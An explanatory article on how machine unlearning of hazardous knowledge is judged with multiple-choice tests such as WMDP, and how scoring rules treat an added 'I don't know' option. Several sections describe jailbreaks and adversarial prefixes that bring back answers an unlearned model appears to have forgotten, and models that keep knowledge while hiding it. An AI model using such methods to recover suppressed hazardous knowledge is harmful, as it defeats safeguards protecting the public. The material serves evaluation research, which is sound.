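# Adding an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice tests of unlearned language models

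## What multiple-choice hazard tests measure and how unlearning is judged by them

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a language model while keeping its other abilities. People want it for privacy, copyright and safety. Safety is a concern because a model trained on much of the scientific literature has picked up some facts that could help somebody build a weapon. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get past a refusal with a prompt worded to avoid it (a "jailbreak"). If the knowledge itself were removed, a jailbreak could not retrieve it.

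Researchers can't simply look inside a model to see whether a fact is still there, so they tend to give it a four-option multiple-choice test before and after unlearning and report how far its accuracy fell. Some now add a fifth option, such as "I don't know", and count how often the unlearned model selects it. The meaning of that count depends on how a language model takes a multiple-choice test, which is rather different from how a person does.

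### How a language model takes the test

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate a reply, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats, but a multiple-choice test can skip this process.

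A harmless example is the question of which planet is closest to the Sun, with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth. The evaluator gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D, with the remaining 0.12 spread over all other tokens. Max-token scoring picks the most probable of the four letters, so the software records B and marks it correct. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* explains that evaluators can also compare the probabilities of the answers themselves ("Mercury" against "Venus") instead of the letters.

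Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, which ranges from minus infinity to 0. The 0.60 above becomes about −0.51 and the 0.03 about −3.51. Logarithms are convenient for answers of several tokens because the tokens' log-probabilities can be added together. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that longer answers then tend to score lower.

Max-token scoring records whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. If all four probabilities were divided by a thousand and the model put nearly all its probability on a meaningless token, the software would still record the same letter. It also records an answer to every question, because the model has no way to leave one blank.

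### The WMDP benchmark

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Developing them cost more than $200,000.

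The test is a proxy because a public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. They kept the 122 discarded biology questions private and used them as a check. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks the dangerous knowledge, at least for one model and one unlearning method.

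WMDP is used both to measure hazard in ordinary models and to judge unlearning. As an example of the first use, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on the biology questions of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, and that one with a low score will "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Much of the later literature repeats the second claim without the word "likely".

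### Three families of unlearning method

Every unlearning method starts from a forget set, the texts or questions whose knowledge the model should lose. Most also train the model on ordinary text so that it keeps its other knowledge and abilities. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) and *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sort the methods into much the same three families.

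Negative preference optimization (NPO) takes the most direct approach to unlearning, training the model to give the forget-set text a lower probability than the original model did.

Other methods disrupt the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to make a prediction. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, leaving little useful information for later layers. RMU uses scientific papers and code repositories as training data, not the WMDP questions.

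Refusal tuning changes how a model replies by training it on forget-set questions paired with answers such as "I don't know". One such method, IDK+AP, adds an "answer preservation" (AP) term that keeps the model answering other questions normally.

### From 25% to "the knowledge is gone"

Before RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 31.2%. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects that serves as a check on everything else, its score barely moved, from 58.1% to 57.1%. The usual argument from numbers like these goes as follows:

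1. The model used to score far above chance, so it had the knowledge.
2. After unlearning, its accuracy is close to 25%.
3. A blind guesser facing four options also scores 25%.
4. So the model is now no better off than a blind guesser, and the knowledge is gone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, say that a successfully unlearned model should score near random guessing. Gu and colleagues likewise hope for a score close to 25%. The Center for AI Safety's release announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, reported that an early version of RMU brought scores down to random chance. It went further by saying that unlearning, unlike refusal training, removes the knowledge "from the model altogether".

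The argument assumes that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers, always selects the right option when it knows it, and otherwise guesses blindly. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. With Zephyr's scores, *k* falls from about 52% to about 8%. The lower score, 31.2%, is near chance but clearly above it, since a blind guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% on 1,273 questions 95% of the time. These estimates of *k* depend on the assumed model of answering, which is doubtful in several ways.

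One weakness is that a model ignorant of the subject won't necessarily score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models saw the answer options of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions without the questions. All three got the same 405 right, presumably from cues in how the options were written. A model that used those cues and guessed blindly on the other 868 would score about 49% while knowing nothing about the subject. That figure is probably too high, since luck accounts for some of the 405, and a model may sometimes recognise which option is a true statement. But the result suggests that a model scoring 25% has lost something besides hazardous facts.

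The forget set is also only loosely linked to the test. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning for long keywords from the correct answers. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers had at least one such keyword in those texts. For biology the share was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidental overlaps in vocabulary. A model that had lost exactly what those texts taught should therefore still answer many WMDP questions correctly. When a method does lower accuracy to 25%, it has affected knowledge well beyond its forget set.

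Lower accuracy is a reasonable sign of forgetting only down to chance level, but researchers often treat lower as better without limit. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, gives 25% as the chance level and says "Lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting". Accuracy far below 25% suggests instead that the model has kept the knowledge, because a model that got every question wrong would need to identify the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

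The guessing floor can also hide forgetting, so a multiple-choice test can understate how well an unlearning method worked. *POPS* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, compared several measures after one simple unlearning method. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.2%, while accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 25.7% to 14.5%.

### Absent, unexpressed or damaged

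The biggest assumption is that a model that stops choosing the right option no longer has the knowledge. But at least three different states of a model can produce the same score near 25%.

The model may no longer have the knowledge, which is the goal of unlearning. It is then like a model that was never trained on the forget set.

The model may still have the knowledge but not express it. The method of Liu and colleagues demonstrates this most clearly because it never changes the model's weights. A separate classifier screens each prompt, and when it flags one as hazardous, the software corrupts the prompt's numerical form before the model processes it. This lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.2% to 24.7% and left its MMLU score unchanged. That is close to a perfect result by the 25% standard, yet the model retains everything it knew before. Liu and colleagues openly say that they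 set out to match the outputs of a model that never saw the data and did not try to change what the weights contain.

The model may also be broken in a more general way, so that it answers badly whatever it knows. Other reports call this over-forgetting when the damage spreads beyond the target. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the original model correctly selected B on a WMDP question, while the NPO and RMU versions both selected D. Without the options, the NPO version repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU version wrote a sentence that didn't answer the question. One example proves little, but they also looked at the scores behind the letters. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to similar values, far below those of the meaningless tokens the model would otherwise have written, so the recorded "D" was only the highest of four very low scores. RMU kept the overall pattern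 of scores closer to the original but changed the order of the letters. The two methods have nearly the same accuracy, at 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes them.

A control test such as MMLU catches some of this damage. The model unlearned with NPO scored 46% on it, and the one unlearned with RMU scored 60%. But MMLU's average can miss damage to subjects close to the target. RMU hardly changed Zephyr-7B's average, but Li and colleagues found that the model's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, though the virology questions cover ordinary textbook material.

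With real hazardous knowledge, nobody knows for certain whether a model lacks the information or still holds it. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) avoided this problem by building small models in which the answer was known, using harmless facts about the birth cities of invented people. Some models never learned the cities of a chosen group. Others learned them and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the information was certain to survive in those layers. Accuracy barely separated the two kinds of model, scoring 0.52 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

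The same experiment shows that general damage and targeted suppression can occur in one model. Kaleem also tracked a control group of invented people whom no model had learned about, so there was nothing to forget. NPO still lowered the log-probability of their correct cities by 10 to 17 units. The drop was larger for the people the models were supposed to forget. The experiment used small models and one-word facts, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over to a large model tested on WMDP, but the ambiguity in the accuracy score very likely does.

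It matters in practice which state a model is in, because someone with the right prompt or a little extra training may bring unexpressed knowledge back, while a damaged model may be safe only because it is useless. Li and colleagues warned that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge but refuse to answer.

The four-option test cannot show that a model doesn't know an answer, because the software always records one of four letters. Gu and colleagues added an option corresponding to "I don't know" to their forget-set questions, to see whether an unlearned model would choose it when it could no longer answer. A model that selects this option may no longer have the answer, or it may be that it would have selected any option in that position.

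## How scoring rules treat an added refusal option

When researchers report that a model selected "I don't know", they usually mean that their software gave that option the highest score. Researchers can compute the score in several ways, and a model that refuses nearly every question under one rule may refuse very few under another.

The example is again the planet question, now with five options: A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Earth and E. Sorry, I don't know the answer. In the formulas below, *x* is the model's input text, which ends in "Answer:", and P(*t* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *t* as the next token.

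### Comparing the letters

Max-token scoring needs only one more letter in the comparison:

> choice = the letter *ℓ* in {A, B, C, D, E} with the highest P(*ℓ* | *x*)

An answer counts as a refusal whenever the model gives E a higher probability than each of the other four letters. The words "I don't know" affect the score only if the model connects them with the letter E. A badly damaged model may fail to do this, and then a bias towards the letter E, or towards the last line of a list, is indistinguishable in the score from a real refusal. Gu and colleagues put the refusal on line E, told the model to respond with a letter only, and ran separate tests to tell the two apart. The fifth option also lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 20%, and a model guessing at random would select the refusal on another 20% of questions.

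Models easily pick up a bias toward a particular answer letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave chat models opinion-poll questions, each with its options in ten different orders. When the prompt included a sample question that happened to end in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat gave C the highest letter score about 85% of the time. When the prompt had no sample and told the model to start its answer with a single letter, C scored highest 32% of the time.

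Scores also depend on smaller details, such as which token counts as an answer letter. Most language models treat "D" and "D" with a space in front of it as different tokens, and evaluators disagree about which one to look up. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this choice alone changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which of 15 models came first on MMLU. Capital and small letters are also separate tokens. If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.15 and "b" 0.02, the most probable single token is "B", but the two forms of A total 0.40 and the two forms of B only 0.32. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) combines the scores of such equivalent tokens when it tests unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and reports many cases in which this changed the top answer. These choices can also affect a refusal-selection rate, since it too depends on which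 letter scores highest.

The wording of an option can also lead a model to choose it for reasons unrelated to the question. WMDP's biology questions include options such as "All of the above", which are usually correct. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that a small model, gemma-2b-it, tended to select them regardless of the other answers. It chose "All of the above" even when that was the first option, where the phrase makes little sense. A refusal also looks unlike the other options, so its wording could plausibly make a model more or less likely to choose it.

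### Letting any token win

Max-token scoring always records a letter. An evaluator can avoid this by letting every token compete:

> choice = the token *t* in the whole vocabulary with the highest P(*t* | *x*)

If the highest-scoring token isn't one of the listed letters, the model has given no valid answer, and the evaluator can count that as a refusal, whether or not the prompt includes a fifth option. Fan and colleagues' NPO model scored the letters far below meaningless tokens, so this rule would count it as refusing, whereas max-token scoring recorded its answer as D.

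This scoring rule counts anything except a bare letter as a refusal, including "Sorry", gibberish, and the word "The" at the start of "The answer is B". It therefore tends to overcount refusals in models that often open with a few introductory words.

This bias can be large. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, looked at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary for several models that had not undergone unlearning. On MMLU, the top token of Llama-3.1-8B was a valid letter on only 9.5% of questions. An evaluator who counted the rest as refusals would report a refusal rate of 90.5%. Yet the model's most probable letter was correct on 63.1% of questions, so it knew many of the answers.

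Cappelletti and colleagues then started the model's reply with a fixed phrase, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", so that a letter would naturally come next. The share of valid letters rose to 99.3%. The fix worked less well for some other models, such as Phi-4-14B, where the share rose from 10.7% to 41.2%.

An unlearning method that changed only how a model opens its replies could therefore greatly raise or lower this kind of refusal rate. A fixed opening phrase reduces the problem but also prevents the model from beginning with "Sorry".

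### Scoring the words of each option

Max-sequence scoring ignores the letters and scores the text of each option. If an option consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, its score is

> sum score = log P(*t*₁ | *x*) + log P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₘ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ₋₁)

An option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. The software picks the option with the highest total, the one closest to zero. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) call this "sequence scoring" in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* and write it as a product of probabilities, which ranks the options in the same order. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) still scores candidate answers with such a sum and adjusts it on some tasks.

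This rule is useful for an added refusal option because it compares the text of the options, so a bias toward the letter E can't make "Sorry, I don't know the answer" win. That option wins when the model gives its text a higher probability as a continuation than the text of any of the four answers.

That can happen without the model becoming any more inclined to refuse. In the invented example below, every option is eight tokens long and, for simplicity, the three wrong answers (the "distractors") have the same score.

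| Option | Mean per token before unlearning | Total before | Mean per token after unlearning | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −1.0 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −24.0 |
| Each distractor | −1.3 | −10.4 | −3.2 | −25.6 |
| Refusal | −1.5 | −12.0 | −1.8 | −14.4 |

Before unlearning, the correct answer scores highest and the refusal lowest. Afterwards, the refusal scores highest by a wide margin. Its probability has fallen to about an eleventh of what it was, but unlearning reduced the probabilities of the four answers much more. The probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of almost nine million.

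After unlearning, the model still gives the correct answer about five times the probability of each distractor, so it would get the question right if the evaluator dropped the refusal and kept the other four scores. If every question went this way, the refusal-selection rate and four-option accuracy would both be 100%, while five-option accuracy would be 0%. A high refusal-selection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report four-option accuracy under the same scoring rule.

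### How the length of an option changes the winner

If the correct answer in the example were two tokens long instead of eight, with its mean after unlearning still −3.0 per token, its total would be −6.0. That is well above the refusal's −14.4, so the model would answer correctly under the sum score.

Many evaluators prefer to divide the total by the number of tokens:

> normalised score = sum score / *m*

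The correct answer now scores −3.0 and the refusal scores −1.8, so the refusal wins. The model, the question and all the probabilities are unchanged, so the division alone turned a right answer into a refusal.

There is no agreed practice for adjusting an option's score for its length. For *HEAD-QA v2*, a set of Spanish healthcare exam questions, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) use the normalised score, expressed as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *MesaNet* (2025) also divides by the number of tokens, but notes that related work uses either unnormalised scores or scores divided by the number of bytes. Bytes measure the length of the written text, so dividing by them makes the result depend less on how a model splits words into tokens.

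Both scores are biased. The sum score favours short options, so the refusal gains against a long technical answer and loses against a one-word answer. On WMDP, this bias is systematic because an answer's length is related to whether it is correct. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with about 25% expected if length were unrelated to correctness. The sum score therefore tends to penalise the correct answer on those questions, which gives a brief refusal an advantage over it that is unrelated to forgetting.

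Normalisation removes the penalty for length but favours options that become easy to predict once they have started. "Sorry, I don't know the answer" is a stock phrase, so most of the words after "Sorry, I don't" are highly predictable whatever the question, but a technical answer may contain an unpredictable term every few tokens.

The refusal in the example had a total log-probability of −14.4 after unlearning. That total could come from a first token at −10 followed by seven tokens at about −0.63 each. The model would then give "Sorry" a chance of roughly 1 in 22,000 as its first word. But each later token would have a probability of about 53%, and the average log-probability of all eight would be −1.8, which is higher than the correct answer's −3.0. A refusal can therefore win the content comparison even though the model would almost never write it.

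### Correcting for common phrases

One remedy is to compare an option's probability after the question with its probability when there is no question. Wiegreffe and colleagues discuss a correction of this kind, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021. In logarithms, it amounts to

> corrected score = log P(option | *x*) − log P(option)

The corrected score measures how much the question raises or lowers the option's probability. In the original example, where each option has eight tokens, suppose the unlearned model gives the refusal a mean of −1.7 per token without the question and each of the four answers a mean of −3.6. The refusal's total goes from −13.6 without the question to −14.4 with it, so its corrected score is −0.8. The correct answer's total goes from −28.8 to −24.0, for a corrected score of +4.8, and each distractor scores +3.2. The correct answer now scores highest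 because the refusal's advantage came entirely from being a common phrase.

I wouldn't be an improvement, however, to apply this correction everywhere.

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction gives an artificially low score to any option that is the answer to many different questions. A refusal is a possible answer to every question, so the correction could also hide refusals that do reflect ignorance. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the correction raised accuracy when the prompt didn't show the options, but generally lowered it for models that benefit from seeing them.

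Content scoring can also understate refusal. A model may divide its probability among several refusals, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "I can't answer that", while the software counts only the exact wording of the option. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this problem "surface form competition". Their example is a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water, where "bath" and "bathtub" take probability from the listed answer, "whirlpool bath".

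Competition between wordings can change which option wins only if the probability left for unlisted wordings is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. For example, if the listed options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of that belonged to the weaker option, it would reach only 0.45 and still lose. After an aggressive method such as NPO, nearly all the probability may be left over, and then this check can't rule out a different winner.

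### Whether the prompt lists the options

Max-sequence scoring works whether or not the model sees the options. For example, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model only the question and computes the normalised score of each answer's text. Other evaluators list all the options before scoring the text of each one.

If the prompt contains only the question, the model scores each option independently of the others. Adding a refusal then leaves the other four scores unchanged, so five-option accuracy can't exceed four-option accuracy, and both can be calculated from one set of scores. But the model can't compare the options or rule any out, and an answer such as "All of the above" refers to nothing. Correa-Guillén and colleagues think this is one reason content scoring did badly on their exam questions. Llama-3.1-70B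 got 83.15% of the English questions right when it wrote its answer, but 54.15% when they scored each option's text independently.

If the prompt lists the options, the model can copy their wording, which makes the exact refusal sentence more probable. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options and giving two worked examples almost eliminated competition between wordings in instruction-tuned models, where it could have affected at most 5% of predictions. But putting more probability on the listed options didn't always improve accuracy, which fell substantially for some models without instruction tuning, such as OPT 30B. Listing a refusal also changes the prompt for the other four options, so it may change their ranking.

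These details matter for *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to WMDP's biology questions and found that an NPO model selected it most of the time. The researchers used max-sequence scoring, which they describe only as ranking the options by content. They don't state whether they divided the scores by length or listed the options in the prompt, though the paper names a code repository that might settle both points.

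In the example with a two-token correct answer, the refusal's total is −14.4 and its mean is −1.8. The refusal scores higher than the correct answer on the sum score only if the correct answer's mean is below −7.2 per token, but on the normalised score that mean only has to be below −1.8. The same refusal-selection rate could therefore reflect severe or fairly mild suppression of the answers, depending on the scoring rule.

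Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a different rule, max-token scoring, to measure ordinary four-option accuracy. The two rules use different probabilities, so a model's preference for the refusal sentence doesn't by itself explain why it chose the wrong letters.

### Reading the answer from generated text

The most direct method is to let the model write a reply and then work out what it chose:

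The choice is *g*(*y*), where *y* is the reply to *x* and *g* assigns *y* to A, B, C, D, E or "no valid answer".

An evaluator can count an answer as a refusal if the model writes "E", writes out the refusal sentence or declines in its own words. Wang and colleagues put explicit selections of a "Refused" option and unprompted refusals into one category. That is reasonable for measuring how often a model declines, but it doesn't show whether the model picked a listed option or ignored the list.

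Here the bias comes mainly from *g*. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of sorting replies to opinion questions. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time, while a language model they fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies was right 99% of the time. For open-ended questions, Gu and colleagues detect refusals with a list of patterns that includes phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry" and "unclear". They checked the list against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements of 4,000 replies. By that standard, about 88% of the replies the list flagged were refusals, and the list caught about 91% of all refusals. Errors of that size hardly matter when one model refuses on 90% of questions and another on 10%, but they could account for a difference of a few percentage points.

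Generated text also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same reply each time a question is asked. Random sampling can give a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A letter score is a quick substitute for reading the reply, and it is useful only if the two usually agree. They often disagreed in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues found that, for Llama2-7b-Chat, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer on up to 66.2% of opinion questions and on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Larger and better models had lower mismatch rates, with 13.2% for Llama2-70b-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b.

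Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section in its written replies, but max-token scoring still recorded a letter each time. Many other mismatches were unrelated to refusal. Cappelletti and colleagues describe one way this can happen: a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with a valid option letter, A, but gives C as the answer. This is less likely with E than with A, because E isn't an English word.

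Two scoring rules can give similar accuracy even when they disagree on many individual answers. On MMLU, Mistral 7b v0.1 had a mismatch rate of 15.1%, but its accuracy was 52.0% from the written answers and 51.2% from the first token. Some mismatches turn a right answer into a wrong one, some do the reverse, and some replace one wrong answer with another. Two rules that give similar accuracy may therefore still give different refusal-selection rates.

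These models are old, but the results are still relevant to unlearning because many WMDP experiments use Zephyr-7B, which is built on Mistral 7B and belongs to the same generation. Unlearning may well widen the gap, since it can affect the answer letters and the written text differently.

Feng and colleagues provide more recent evidence from unlearned models. They added an adversarial prefix, a string of text optimised to bring back forgotten answers, to the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy was 53.9% when they compared letter probabilities and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. In another experiment, they took 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects and searched for a short string that would make the model give the right answer. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by NPO and RMU, and the verdict depended on the scoring rule:

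- When only the four letters competed, both unlearned models did slightly worse than the original.
- When the correct letter had to beat every token in the vocabulary, both did much worse.
- When the model had to write out the correct answer, the RMU model generally did worse than the original, but the NPO model tended to do better.

These results show that a researcher could describe the same NPO model as having forgotten a little, a lot or nothing by changing only how the answer is read. They don't measure how much knowledge was left because, as Feng and colleagues warn, an optimised string can itself carry information about the answers.

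The disagreement can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example in which a model unlearned with RMU chose the wrong option on a WMDP question, but its written explanation included part of the correct option. Max-token scoring would count that question as forgotten.

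## How models that have not been unlearned use refusal in multiple-choice tests

An unlearned model's rate of choosing refusal is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary models choose it in the same kind of test. On four-option questions, ordinary models hardly ever refuse, even when the questions are hazardous ones that they often refuse in conversation or hard ones that they mostly get wrong.

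### The same WMDP questions with and without options

The best evidence on hazardous questions comes from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave all the WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in two forms. The multiple-choice form listed options A to D and told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. The open form left out the options, so the researchers reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. For example, "Which of the following genes" became "What genes".

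For the open questions, they sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice questions, they allowed any token as the answer and counted everything except A, B, C or D as a refusal, which should have caught any refusals.

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open replies, or about 10%. Qwen refused in 375 of 29,344, or a little over 1%. Llama's refusals were concentrated on certain questions, some of which it refused in at least six of its ten replies. When the same questions came with options and the letter-only instruction, both models almost always gave a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the models were right about as often on the questions they had refused as on the others, with no significant correlation between refusal and correctness.

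A model that has not been unlearned can refuse a question in conversation even when it knows the answer. Its multiple-choice score gives almost no indication of whether it would refuse the same question from a real user.

### The instruction to output only a letter

The open and multiple-choice forms differed in both the options and the instruction, so Epifantsev and colleagues ran another experiment to see which one stopped the refusals. They used 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in the open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. Every prompt listed the four options and ended in "Answer:". Some prompts added only a sentence describing the task, such as "Answer the following multiple-choice question. Exactly one option is correct." Others also told the model to respond with only a letter.

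The researchers measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that". In the open form, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with this token, compared with 1.7% of its other replies.

With only the question and options, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding the sentence describing the task left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction to answer with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings had much the same effect, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the user's message or in the system prompt (the background instructions that come before the user's message). Qwen also settled on a letter only when instructed to, though that test used just 40 questions.

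So the options alone don't stop Llama from refusing. Most of the effect comes from the instruction. The figure of 0.5 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers checked the meaning of "I" only on open questions, and a reply to a question with options could begin "I think the answer is B". "I" is also the first word of "I don't know", so this measure doesn't show why a model declines.

Some unlearning tests, including the one by Gu and colleagues, use the same instruction. The instruction probably prevents most refusals in the model's own words, so the added refusal option is almost the only way left for the model to decline.

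### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the effect in the models' activations using a tuned lens, which estimates from each layer's activations what the model would output if it stopped there. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero in all layers. In the open form, the refusal token's probability rose gradually over many layers.

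Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the cosine similarity between its activations and this direction was 0.11 to 0.12. When the same questions were multiple choice, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen's values followed the same order, but they were all near zero and came from few questions, so the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

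They then tested whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal. They disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers did little. This supports the idea that the two processes compete, but less strongly than the prompt experiment does. The effect was modest, with the correct letter still about 13 times as probable as "I", and it did not appear in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt required a letter.

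None of these tests offered a refusal option, so a model could decline only by disobeying the instruction to choose from A to D. If the list had included "E. I don't know", a model could have declined and still followed the instruction. The near-zero refusal rate therefore doesn't predict how often a model would select E.

### Adding "I don't know" to ordinary questions

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four small models 400 questions each, drawn equally from four tests of common sense, science and academic knowledge. Each model answered every question twice, once with four options and once with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. They told the models to answer with only the letter. The counts below sum their results across the four tests.

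| Model | Wrong answers with four options | Of these, changed to "I don't know" | Right answers changed to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | 173 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 155 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 176 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 140 | 3 | 1 |

Together, the four models chose "I don't know" on 32 of 1,600 questions, or 2%. They chose it on 3.3% of the questions they had got wrong and 1.2% of those they had got right, so the choice was only weakly related to ignorance. On the hardest test, SuperGPQA, Llama got 68 of 100 questions wrong and never chose "I don't know".

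A low refusal-selection rate is therefore no evidence that a model knows the answers. If an unlearned model selects the refusal most of the time, lack of knowledge is probably not the only reason, because models that have not been unlearned usually pick a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. The best comparison is still the same model before unlearning, with the same questions and prompt.

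The extra option also changed many answers from one ordinary option to another. Of the 644 answers that were wrong with four options, 301 moved to a different ordinary option with five, as did 138 of the 956 right answers. Some of these changes probably happened because the inserted line changed the letters of the options below it. Because of these changes, refusals alone can't explain a gap between four-option and five-option accuracy.

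Larger models behave similarly on this kind of question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four tests and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models chose it on 0.2% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

On true-or-false logic puzzles, by contrast, the same models selected "Unknown", offered as a third option, on 15% to 69% of puzzles, even though every puzzle had a definite answer. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models selected that word almost as often. One reply described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

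Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option from the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown". Average accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the models could answer these puzzles and abstained because of the prompt. That seems too strong, because if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, 66% accuracy means that it knew only about a third of the answers. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty. But the results do show that a model can often select an extra option even when the option's wording doesn't mean "I don't know".

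WMDP's questions resemble the four-option tests much more than they resemble the logic puzzles, so the low rates on those tests are the better baseline for WMDP. The puzzles are unusual because "Unknown" is a natural answer to whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

The wording of the extra option can matter too. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, used an extra option to signal that the model had finished selecting. It reports that models tended to select slightly too many answers when this option read "I don't know" instead of "None of the above".

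### When wrong answers cost points

A model may avoid "I don't know" because an ordinary test gives no reason to choose it. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing is the best policy. Two studies instead gave models a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told models how many points they would gain for a right answer and lose for a wrong one. Refusing, by outputting the letter N, scored zero. If *p* is the probability that the model's best answer is right, it should answer only when

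> *p* × reward − (1 − *p*) × penalty > 0

which is the same as *p* > penalty / (reward + penalty). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 11%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so in that case the model should never refuse.

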